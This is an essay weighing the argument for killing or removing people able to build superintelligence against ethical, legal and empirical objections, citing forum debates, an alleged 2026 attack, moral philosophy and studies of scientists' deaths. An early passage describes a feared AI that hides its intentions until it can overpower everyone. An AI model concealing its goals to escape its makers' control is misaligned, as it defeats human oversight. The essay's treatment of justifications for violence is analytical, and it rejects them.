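# Killing or Removing People Who Could Build Dangerous AI: The Argument and the Ethical and Legal Objections

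## The proposal, where it comes from and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. None exists yet. Some researchers think one could kill everyone on Earth, and people who hear this sometimes infer that, if it is true, it would be right to kill, imprison or otherwise remove the people able to build one. Most of them mean this as an objection. They find the conclusion monstrous and take it as a sign that something is wrong with the fear or with the people who hold it. A few isolated individuals seem to have meant it literally.

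### Why some researchers fear superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that superintelligence is such a risk starts with how engineers build AI systems today. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) summarizes it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Humans write a fairly small piece of code that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person. Nobody decided what those numbers should do, and nobody can simply read the system's goals from them. A method of control that works on a weaker system may therefore fail on one much smarter than its makers. Engineers usually learn from such failures and try again, but if a system hid its intentions until it could overpower everyone, there might be nobody left to do so.

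Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can still avoid, not as a forecast. They also note that hundreds of leading scientists, developers and public figures have warned of extinction. That many signatures is good evidence that the worry is not a fringe one, but it is of little use in estimating how likely extinction is.

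Others dispute the danger, and much of the dispute is about alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that fit with human values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers replying to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, describe an "alignment survival story" in which AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because alignment succeeded. They doubt this story, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones. One of their critics defends it as plausible. One can also doubt that anything much smarter than a human is coming soon, or at all. These disagreements are hard to settle because no superintelligence exists to test. Most of the objections to killing AI researchers do not depend on which side is right.

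### Who, what and by whom

"Removing the people who could build it" runs together three questions that have quite different answers.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who is the target? | People who are building such a system; people who could build one, whether or not they intend to |
| What happens to them? | A ban on certain work; exile; detention; death |
| Who does it? | A state under law; a state in secret; a private person or group |

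The proposal has twenty-four possible versions, which combine two kinds of target, four treatments and three kinds of agent, and an argument for one version may not support another.

A proposal aimed at people who are able to build a superintelligence reaches many who have done nothing towards one and never will. Ability depends on what a person knows, not on an activity they could stop. The people with that knowledge include retired engineers, graduate students, people who left the field in alarm, and many of those who now work on making AI safe.

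Elimination means killing a person so that he or she cannot contribute to a technology. Control of persons means restricting what people with certain knowledge may do or publish, or where they may go, without killing them. This is a very wide category, which includes both publication bans and imprisonment.

Private violence is force used by individuals or groups without legal authority, while lawful force is used by a state under published rules that people can know in advance and avoid breaking. Yudkowsky relies mainly on this distinction. He claims that people can predict lawful force and avoid it. For example, people who pay their taxes know that the state will not shoot them over taxes. He also claims that ordinary people see a difference between a call for a law and a call for street violence. He does not claim that lawful force is always just, and he grants that laws can be terrible.

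One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay accepts the value of predictable punishment but denies that states have a monopoly on it. The commenter argues that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms the Crown was violating, and that plenty of states use force capriciously. This seems right about a state that kills in secret. A government does the killing, but nobody can learn the rule and avoid breaking it, so the killing is neither private violence nor lawful force in the sense just given, and it needs its own defence.

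These distinctions also separate elimination from proposals that people confuse with it. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building superintelligence, which states would enforce by military means if diplomacy failed. In the table's terms, the target is people who are building, the treatment is a ban on certain work, and the agent is a group of states acting under a rule published in advance. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* departs further from the law, since it defends espionage and preparations for sabotage against rival countries' AI projects. But the attacks it discusses are on data centres, and an argument for disabling a building does not by itself justify killing the people who work there.

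### The idea in fiction and on forums

The most famous version of the proposal is in the film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Sarah Connor learns that the work of an engineer, Miles Dyson, will lead to Skynet, an AI system that starts a nuclear war against humanity, and she sets out to kill him. Unlike any real person, she has a visitor from the future who can tell her which engineer matters and what his research will lead to. Even with that advantage, she wounds Dyson but cannot bring herself to kill him. He changes course because he is told what his work will cause, and he dies helping to destroy it.

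A more elaborate version comes from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains. His ideas were in circulation by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview he had given to *Wired*. Cosmists want to build "artilects", artificial intellects far beyond the human level, and Terrans want to stop them. In Finney's summary, the Cosmists eventually escape an Earth that the Terrans dominate.

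The book that followed in 2005, *The Artilect War*, has a much bloodier plot. In de Garis's own summary, the Terrans decide they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the survival of billions of people. They have to attack before the artilects exist, because afterwards it will be too late to fight them. He predicts that the debate will turn violent in stages, first with assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, then with a Terran seizure of world government and a purge. But the Cosmists, who also know the Terrans' reasoning, arm themselves, and the resulting war kills billions.

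De Garis is predicting this, not recommending it. He was directing a brain-building project at the time, called himself highly ambivalent, and reported that his audiences split roughly evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects. The figure of billions deserves little trust, since he extrapolates it from the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. The scenario is still interesting because the Terrans resort to mass killing to save billions of lives, and billions die because their opponents anticipated that reasoning.

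The idea appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed risks from AI, in a post titled *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*. The surviving text begins with the argument that an AI that does not care about humans is probably easier to build than a friendly one, so whoever ignores friendliness will probably finish first. After a fierce reaction, the author blanked out what followed and protested that it was armchair thinking about a hypothetical problem, not a plan of action. In the comments, the author added that the only solution in view was "morally abhorrent" and that they had posted to find a better one.

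Several of the replies anticipate the later debate. Commenters credited Carl Shulman, another participant, with the observation that in any plausible situation such a crime would almost certainly worsen humanity's prospects in return for an unlikely and limited gain. On his view the danger is less that careful reasoners will turn to murder than that the talk will encourage unstable people who do not think things through. That danger was apparently not imaginary: another commenter wrote that an AI researcher had reported at least two death threats from readers of arguments about AI risk. (This is second-hand, and the comment gives no details.)

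The question came up again on LessWrong in 2023, when a user asked more bluntly why violence against AI laboratories was taboo if the alternative was extinction. The user specified that "violence" included cyberattacks. Most respondents said that attacks would fail and would ruin the chance of agreement on anything better. The user repeatedly replied that slowing the laboratories even a little would gain time.

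### Who defends it

The people who state the conclusion are mostly critics. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* claims that a consistent utilitarian (someone who judges acts by their total consequences) must accept more extreme responses as the possible harm grows, and asks what such a person should do once petitions and policy have failed. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic of the movement, makes a more careful claim in remarks that Futurism printed. Torres says that a person can hold these beliefs and stay committed to nonviolence, but that the mindset inclines people to think any measure might be justifiable. This psychological claim could be true even if the argument for violence is bad.

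People who fear extinction say that they do not draw this conclusion. According to the 2026 post *You can't trust violence*, calls to attack AI companies had for several years come from people taunting those who were worried, along the lines of "if you really believed it, you would be bombing them". Yudkowsky says much the same about some of his opponents. Both accounts come from people with an obvious interest in saying so. Dossier has the opposite interest and still grants that the prominent figures condemned violence. The activist groups have condemned it too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, said after an attack in April 2026 that it "unequivocally condemns" all forms of violence. Stop AI, a group that favours civil disobedience, says in a statement carried by Fortune's *Pause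 AI and Stop AI* (2026) that it told the man prosecutors later accused of that attack that he would be banned from its forum if he talked of violence.

Still, some people have defended something close to the proposal. In the *Sarah Connor* thread, one commenter argued that an intelligence agency could rightly use force, as a last resort, against people who were about to switch on a dangerous system and resisted a raid. The same commenter refused to claim that right for private persons, so this is a defence of state force against people in the act of building. The commenter who cited Charles I went further and wrote that we should not hope for sane people to "abstain from acting against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone". The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* alleges that the man accused of the April attack was carrying a document that advocated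 killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. If the allegation is true, the document openly advocated elimination by private violence.

These are fragments, and it is hard to know how much to infer from the lack of anything fuller. By its own account, the post *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* deliberately leaves out the best case for violence so that no one can quote it out of context. A commenter there pointed out that people who support terrorism are unlikely to come forward to correct the post's mistakes. So the public record probably understates how many people find the argument tempting. Some of the sympathy for violence may also have little to do with extinction. Transformer reports that members of the anti-AI public celebrated the April attack and AI safety insiders rebuked it.

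### The argument in six premises

The inference from "AI could kill everyone" to "so kill the people who make it" needs six premises, though critics usually state it in one step.

1. The stakes are vast: a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, has a substantial chance of ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects.
2. Removing people who could build it would lower that chance.
3. It is permissible to harm those people, either because their own conduct has cost them their protection or because the lives at stake outweigh it.
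4. Nothing milder would do.
5. Whoever does the removing can identify the right people.
6. The side effects are not worse than the gain.

The conclusion follows only if all six are true. Even if the danger is real and killing researchers would reduce it, the killing is needless if an enforceable ban would reduce it as much. If nothing milder is available but the killers choose the wrong people, harmless people die and the dangerous work continues. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* concentrates on side effects. It predicts that frightened executives would speed up, laboratories would shut out external auditors, and China would break off contact with any movement linked to such attacks. The post offers no data for these guesses, but the argument for elimination needs an equally speculative guess in the other direction.

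Someone who gave each of the six premises a 70% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would have to put the chance that all six are true at about 12%. The premises are not really independent, since picking the wrong people is one way removal could fail to lower the risk, so this person's figure should probably be somewhat higher.

A utilitarian who thinks 12% is enough when everyone's life is at stake might be assuming that removal has little effect in the other 88% of cases. If removal fails and makes a treaty harder to reach, the chance of extinction rises, and the same stakes count against the act. The case for removal depends on how much it would lower the risk, and a person can be nearly certain of catastrophe while thinking that removal would leave the risk unchanged or raise it. This is roughly Yudkowsky's position. He accepts the first premise about as fully as anyone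 does but denies that private violence would achieve anything.

His reply, "it would not work", answers Dossier's complaint that no prominent figure has said what follows once lawful means fail, but only as long as the reply is true. Someone who came to believe that a particular killing would work could accept everything else he says and go ahead. An objection to the third premise, on the grounds that it is wrong to harm these people at all, would still apply.

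## The argument from the size of the stakes

Most of the pull of the inference comes from its first premise. If everyone's life is at stake, one killing looks small by comparison, and people sometimes put the comparison into figures. They use expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability and adds the results up:

expected gain = (fall in the probability of extinction) × (lives at stake) − (harm done)

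About 8 billion people are alive today, so an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million counts as saving 8,000 lives. If the act takes one life, the net gain is still 7,999 lives, and counting future generations would make it far larger. Nobody could detect a change in probability that small. It can therefore seem that any act that lowers the probability at all is justified.

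### Whether the act helps at all

These figures assume that the act helps. Suppose that killing somebody would shift the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but nobody knows in which direction. A shift of that size equals 80,000 lives in expectation. If there is a 40% chance that the risk falls and a 60% chance that it rises, the expected result is 32,000 lives saved minus 48,000 lost, a net loss of 16,000. With the odds reversed, it is a net gain of 16,000. Two people could therefore agree completely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether the act would save lives on balance.

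Larger stakes do not settle the disagreement. If the act lowers the risk with probability p and otherwise raises it by the same amount, the expected net gain is 80,000 × (2p − 1) lives, minus the harm. If the harm is one death, p must be above roughly 50.0006% for the net gain to be positive. Counting a thousand times as many lives would move that threshold closer to 50% but never below it, because the extra lives count equally whether the act lowers the risk or raises it.

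The two shifts may well be unequal. A killing that works might delay one project by a few months, while one that backfires might leave the world without a treaty. If the loss were three times the gain, p would have to be above 75%.

Probably no one could estimate p to within ten percentage points, let alone a fraction of one. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that p is low. It predicts, among other effects, that violence would drive cautious researchers out of the field and leave it to people who tolerate more risk, and that opponents could stage an attack and blame it on safety advocates. It adds that even people who think extinction almost certain have a lot to lose, because a rise in its probability from 98% to 99% would mean 80 million more expected deaths, based on today's population. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested instead that terrorism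 could make a pause more likely by drawing attention to the cause and frightening people into behaving differently. Another commenter there had reviewed the research on protests, and was 80% confident that violent protests do not work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Those figures are about whether protesters get what they want, and nobody has data on how violence would affect the risk of extinction.

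A person with no idea either way should put p at 50%. The lives on the two sides then cancel, leaving only the harm in the formula.

Defenders can fairly complain that this objection would also rule out campaigning for a treaty, which few people think is wrong. A campaign might backfire too, for example by convincing a government that superintelligence is a weapon worth racing for. But a killing does certain and irreversible harm, while a campaign does almost no certain harm and can be stopped if it goes badly. So it seems reasonable to demand much better evidence for p before killing someone than before campaigning, even though the uncertainty is similar.

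### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Even if we knew that one person's death would lower the risk very slightly, many philosophers would still object to relying on the formula, because it leads to fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of a vast value outweigh every ordinary consideration. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he does not get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough number, anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by lives has to pay him.

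With 8 billion lives at stake, lowering the risk by one in 8 billion saves one life on average. The formula would therefore permit killing anyone whose death lowered the risk by more than that. This would include many people besides engineers, perhaps even a mathematics teacher whose pupils go into AI, or a campaigner against AI whose offensive behaviour discredits the cause.

People on the other side can use the formula as well. One commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* wrote that every reader will be dead within a century without AI, but perhaps not with it. About 5 million people die every month. Someone who expected superintelligence to prevent most of those deaths could calculate that it is right to kill the people delaying it.

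People who fear AI often answer that the probability they assign to catastrophe is not tiny. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI risk, puts the chance that humanity is on an irreversible path to catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%, though he says that anything from 10% to 90% would be reasonable. This is a good answer to the charge that the fear itself is a Pascal's mugging. But it gives little support to the case for killing, because the formula uses the change in probability that one death makes, which can be tiny even if catastrophe is likely.

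A harder reply is that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences of its own. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) considers a series of trades. Someone who can save ten lives for certain should presumably prefer a 99.9% chance of saving a million. Each further trade gives up a little more probability for vastly more lives, until the person holds a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an astronomical number. To avoid ending up there, the person must either refuse a trade that looked excellent or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) goes further and argues that we should accept the fanatical conclusion.

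Small probabilities should not be dismissed just because they are small. People rightly vote and wear seat belts because of small probabilities, but those can be estimated from records of past elections and car crashes. No such records exist for the effect of a single death on the chance of human extinction, so a person can choose almost any small number and never be shown to be wrong.

### Constraints on killing

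Other objections would apply even if the estimates were good. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of having fewer rights violated. On this view it is wrong to murder one innocent person to prevent two other murders. If the constraint is absolute, it is also wrong to do so to prevent 8 billion deaths.

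Few people can accept that last step. If killing one person were certain to save everybody else, and that person would otherwise die with them, refusing would be very hard to defend. Nozick himself left open whether constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

In *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), the legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a view now called threshold deontology. It holds that a prohibition applies even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm, but gives way once the consequences of keeping it become bad enough. This view is very useful to a defender of elimination, since extinction would pass any threshold that anyone has proposed.

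But it is unclear what must pass the threshold. Moore's view is attractive in cases where a great many people will die unless somebody acts, and the act will save them. A killing that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is very different, because it will almost certainly save nobody. Treating it as equivalent to rescuing 8,000 people assumes that a tiny chance of saving everyone counts the same as the certainty of saving a proportionally smaller number. Someone who accepts a constraint on killing has no particular reason to agree. On the more natural reading, a killing meets the threshold only if it has a substantial chance of preventing extinction.

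Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it were 1,000 lives, killing an innocent person to save 999 people would be murder, but it would become permissible once one more person was in danger. *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in AI safety, raises a similar difficulty about a person who keeps to a norm while rivals gain by breaking it. The post finds no convincing number for how badly that person must be losing before breaking the norm is acceptable, and doubts that reaching one would make a forbidden act permissible.

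Moore could answer that many boundaries are vague and we manage to use them anyway. That is a fair defence of the theory, but in practice the person who wants to kill would also be the one estimating how many lives the killing would save. A prohibition that lapses above some number of lives is therefore weakest against the people most inclined to exaggerate.

### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) contains the best-known argument that extreme danger can override the ban on killing innocent people. Walzer uses Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, as a Nazi victory would have been. He argues that if a political community has no other way to defend itself in such an emergency, its leaders may do what would otherwise be forbidden. His example is the British bombing of German cities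 when Britain was fighting almost alone and had hardly any other means of striking Germany.

Extinction is at least as horrifying as anything Walzer had in mind, but his other conditions, including imminence, are harder to meet. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* quotes a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that people in the industry believe AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade. If they are right, that is frighteningly soon, but governments still have time to try other things. The Terrans in de Garis's scenario reason that a danger which allows no second attempt has to be met early. That argument has some force, but it would also have justified many preventive wars against enemies who never attacked.

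Walzer also thought that the permission ends when the emergency does. By his account, the emergency had passed once the United States and the Soviet Union were in the war, and most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that. The people in charge of the bombing also overestimated its effectiveness, even though they had photographs and intelligence staff. The Butt Report of August 1941, an official British study, found that only about one in three of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

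Walzer's argument applies to political communities, not individuals. He wrote that even people whose own lives are in immediate danger may attack only their attackers. (A later section on liability to defensive harm discusses whether people who build AI count as attackers.) One could object that humanity has no government to declare an emergency on its behalf, so if states do nothing, nobody is left to act. But the leaders Walzer had in mind answer to a community for what they do, and he thought they remain guilty of a wrong even when the emergency excuses them. Private killers hold no such position, and they do not gain it by being alarmed when governments fail to act.

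### Rules for people who make mistakes

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that only consequences matter. But most consequentialists do not recommend deciding case by case whom to kill. Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) set out a two-level version, in which people follow simple rules in daily life and weigh consequences mainly when calmly choosing those rules.

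Astral Codex Ten applies this to the assassination of elected leaders. Somebody with a gun always thinks the current leader is a disaster, and a country where such people acted on their opinions would collapse or turn into a security state. The rule against assassination therefore holds even though bad leaders can cause thousands of deaths and killing one may look beneficial. It applies even to the rare person whose forecast is correct, because far more people believe they are brilliant forecasters than actually are.

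J. J. C. Smart called keeping a rule in such a case "rule worship". If the rule exists to produce good results, and you know that breaking it here would save everyone, keeping it seems perverse. Many rule consequentialists accept part of the criticism. Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), for instance, includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, and extinction would certainly count as a disaster.

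A rule that permits killing to prevent disaster has to be judged by how everyone who thought it applied to them would act. As *You can't trust violence* points out, people who bombed abortion clinics justified it as preventing the murder of unborn children. They too believed that a very large number of lives were at stake. A rule consequentialist could perhaps allow an exception that takes effect only when a court or legislature agrees that there is a disaster to prevent, but that exception would not justify someone acting alone.

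A would-be attacker might say instead that the AI companies have already broken the peace by endangering everyone. Astral Codex Ten thinks that a norm can stop being binding once opponents are violating it and gaining by doing so. But it also warns that somebody will always be eager for a sign that the norm has failed. It holds that the several recent attempts to kill President Trump do not justify retaliation, and that even a successful one would not.

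Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2008, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. According to a commenter under his 2026 essay, when people asked whether he would approve of a killing that worked, he denied having said that he would and linked to the 2008 essay.

Yudkowsky speculates in the essay that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group, while behaving in ways that tend to benefit themselves. For example, a revolutionary sincerely thinks he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, but once he takes power, it corrupts him too, without his having planned it. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, the fact that seizing power or killing someone *seems* altruistic is poor evidence that it is.

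Yudkowsky's remedy is a pair of rules that sound paradoxical. For the tribe's own sake, its members should not cheat their way into power or commit murder, even if the tribe would gain from it. He considers limiting the rule about power to cases where taking it *seems* to benefit the tribe, but thinks this less wise because people would answer that the tribe really would be better off with them in charge. He then takes up the standard philosophical case in which the only way to save five people is to push one in front of a train. A human could reply that people with corrupted hardware can never be as certain as the example requires, but Yudkowsky calls this reply a dodge and says that we should be willing to face such cases. He also grants that an AI without the bias might be right to push. He therefore objects to the killing because he thinks humans who reason this way produce terrible results,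 not because he thinks it is inherently wrong. He describes his view as consequentialism "one meta-level up".

The evolutionary explanation is plausible but speculative, and the essay mentions "historical statistics" without giving any. The explanation also fits revolutionaries better than assassins. An assassin who expects life in prison gets no obvious benefit from his crime, although he may enjoy thinking of himself as the only person brave enough to save the world.

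Bias can also favour inaction, because doing nothing is safe and comfortable and people have a motive to find reasons for it. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm their self-interested acts do to others, would need the opposite rule. Which bias is worse in humans is a factual question. For murder, the bias towards acting seems fairly clearly worse, since there is a long record of people who killed for a cause and were wrong about it. That judgement is about humans in general and will not convince someone who is sure of being an exception, although the essay claims that the bias would produce this same certainty.

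### The charge of inconsistency

Critics often use this argument against people who warn that AI is about to kill everyone. They say that anyone who really believed this would endorse violence, so those who do not endorse it either do not believe their own warning or are hiding their conclusion that violence is justified.

Several critics have made versions of this charge. Dossier says those who fear extinction have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". According to Shapira, the commentator Sarah Haider holds that she would call for violence, or at least condone it, if she expected AI to cause a catastrophe. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs sets out the reasoning in steps that end with making superintelligence illegal, and says the people who accept it "wisely stop" there. Goedecke reports, without endorsing it, that some people made the charge of insincerity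 when the Anthropic researcher resigned.

An exchange on Shapira's programme suggests that the charge's appeal comes partly from an ambiguity in the word "violence". Shapira asked his guest John Alioto, an AI engineer who considers Yudkowsky's language violent, whether a high estimate of the danger implies calling for violence. Alioto said that this was "an absolutely valid argument". Shapira then explained that he meant condoning attacks like the one in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alioto categorically rejected that. They had spent most of an hour discussing military enforcement of a treaty. A strong belief in the danger plausibly commits people to supporting something like that, but it does not commit them to supporting the firebombing of a house.

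As for insincerity, Goedecke notes that many AI researchers hold the belief seriously and that people have been writing about it since the mid-2000s, before there were AI companies like today's whose share prices they could have been trying to raise. Nonviolence is also weak evidence of disbelief, because someone who believes in the danger but thinks killing would not reduce it will be as peaceful as someone who doesn't believe in it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares this with the years after 1945, when many people feared that a world full of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war. They worked for an agreement to limit the spread of the weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

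Another of Yudkowsky's comparisons is less successful. He writes that killing puppies does not cure cancer, so it makes no difference how certain you are that your child has cancer. A commenter objected that nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, whereas the head of an AI company plainly has something to do with AI, and suggested imagining a parent who kills cigarette smokers instead. This comparison is better because the victims have a real connection to the danger, and killing them still looks useless.

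RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) makes a weaker charge, that apocalyptic language about AI may have become dangerous in itself. This could well be true of some listeners. It would be a reason to speak carefully and condemn attacks, but it doesn't affect whether AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky mocks critics who seem to think it does, as though the laws of physics guaranteed that no fact could ever help someone argue for violence.

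### Why a ban differs from an attack

Yudkowsky's main answer to the challenge is that preventing superintelligence would take a ban that holds everywhere, because a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet from where it was built. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, he writes, developers could build it there. His organisation's draft treaty would gather the expensive specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

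This makes the problem unlike most others that activists work on. Stopping one coal-fired power station prevents some warming. But Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. An attack on one executive or laboratory would achieve even less if other people took over the work.

One commenter thought that this understates the value of delay. If a leading laboratory shut down, the world might gain months to agree on a law or make progress on alignment, and local restrictions in several countries could add up. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that partial measures are pointless. Another commenter replied that some local efforts build the coalition needed for a global ban, while others, such as political violence, damage it. A murder is unlikely to serve as a model for other countries in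 the way that a national law can.

A ban would also rely on lawful force, which people can predict and avoid. Altman would have to obey a rule against building superintelligence, like everyone else on Earth, and Yudkowsky wants him to face no other threat of violence. The targets of an assassination campaign cannot learn what the rules are, and stopping work might not save them.

Shapira and Alioto disagree about how far this covers Yudkowsky's 2023 statement that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Shapira regards the airstrike as the last step in a conditional policy, the same in kind as enforcing any serious treaty. Alioto points out that the statement makes no exception for countries that never signed, or for the people inside the building. He would have accepted the phrase "sufficient enforcement", even knowing it might include military action. The dispute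 is partly about wording, but the point about non-signatories is substantive. A non-signatory that receives a clear warning can predict the strike and avoid it, but it has not agreed to the rule, and whether force against it would be lawful depends on more than predictability.

Commenters under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also objected that states can be lawless. Besides the one who cited Charles I, a commenter living in Russia wrote that the distinction between lawful and unlawful violence had felt strange because the Russian authorities draft some laws so broadly that everyone breaks them. In this account, officials can then punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law, so nobody can avoid punishment by obeying the rules.

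Yudkowsky does limit his description to a well-functioning state and says that not every country has one, but his ban would also have to operate in countries without one. The Russian commenter thought the ban might work in Russia, because the government had easily made technology companies block customers who evade its internet controls. That is some reason to think such a state could enforce a ban on chips, and also to worry about what else it would do with the power. But lawless states do not make private violence more predictable, because assassins do not publish rules.

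Another commenter asked what people should do if lawmakers refuse to act, given how much money AI companies can spend on politics. Someone answered that stopping AI by private violence would mean defeating the militaries of the United States, China, and any other country that protects its AI industry, and that this is much harder than winning a vote.

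## Whether removing scientists stops a technology

Killing a scientist slows a technology only if nobody else does the work. A person is replaceable to the extent that others would do their work if they were gone. If AI researchers are highly replaceable, removing some of them would barely change when a superintelligence arrives. In that case, the second premise of the argument for elimination fails, however large the stakes are.

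Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are highly replaceable. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that no single researcher holds the secret to building a superintelligence. If an accident killed the person about to make the next advance, someone else would make a different one a few months later. He thinks companies are replaceable too. If the head of a laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would replace them. If the owners shut it down, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere and other companies would buy the chips. AI researchers often give much the same reason for not resigning, and Yudkowsky says it is sound, whether or not it is also an excuse.

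He gives no data for this, but the history of science offers some support. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. But such a list is weak evidence about how often a discovery depends on one person, because if that person fails to make it and nobody else does, there is no discovery to record. Better evidence comes from events that removed scientists for reasons unrelated to how their research was going.

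### When eminent scientists die

Sudden deaths are useful to economists because their timing is close to random. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008, final version 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them to a similar researcher whose own eminent coauthor was still alive.

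The bereaved coauthors' output, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals they published in, fell by about 8% relative to the matched group. The gap became statistically clear after three or four years and never closed. Grief or an interrupted project is a poor explanation, because the average coauthor had last published with the dead scientist nine years earlier. The decline was larger among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's, but no larger when the dead scientist had been well connected to the people who award grants. The paper concludes that the coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

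This is the best evidence for the view that individual researchers matter, but it is about colleagues, and a field can do well even when some of the people in it do badly. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields. It started with the deaths of 452 scientists, about four in ten of them sudden, and used software to find all the papers closely related in topic to each scientist's recent work. It then compared the resulting 3,076 narrow subfields, each of which had lost a leading figure, with 31,142 subfields around scientists who were still alive.

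| Papers in the subfield by | Change after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| Past collaborators of the dead scientist | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| All authors | +5.2% |

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, which is why a large fall among them weighs less than a modest rise among everyone else. The overall rise of 5.2% is uncertain. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 11%, so there may have been no change at all, but a large fall looks unlikely. (The counts leave out the dead scientists' own papers, which somebody who wanted a true total would have to subtract.)

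The extra papers came mostly from people who had worked in other fields and who drew on different literature. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, and most of the newcomers entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. On this evidence, killing a field's most brilliant member would often fail to slow the field down.

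Science as a whole may still have lost, because the newcomers must have left other work undone. Publishing more papers also doesn't necessarily bring a field closer to building a particular machine. The paper warns against applying its findings to subjects with tiny teams, such as pure mathematics, or with huge shared equipment, such as particle physics, and training the largest AI systems resembles particle physics more than laboratory biology. The deaths it studied were also natural and spread over three decades, so they were unlikely to frighten anyone. A campaign of murder might scare newcomers away, or it might make the survivors more determined.

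### Dismissals, bombs and émigrés

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwanted scientists from German universities. Within a few years it had removed well over a tenth of the country's academic physicists, chemists and mathematicians, a far larger loss than any single death. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare them.

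Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) tracked the scientists who kept their posts from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that losing colleagues in their own department made them less productive, even when the colleagues had been very good. His *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) did find a loss in the output of whole departments, and compared the effect of the dismissals with that of Allied bombing during the war. Losing 10% of a department's human capital lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differ), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

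The two findings are compatible because a department loses the work of the people who left even if those who stay publish as much as before. It may also train worse successors. The research-data company Clarivate notes that the results were quite different for younger scientists, whom Waldinger studied in another paper, on mathematicians.

A defender of elimination could cite the 2016 result, since it seems to show that scientists mattered more than buildings. But a department can decline because its best people have moved to another department, in which case the subject as a whole loses little. The relative importance of people and equipment is also probably different for AI, because researchers who train large systems need data centres that cost billions of dollars, while a German mathematician in 1933 needed a desk and a library.

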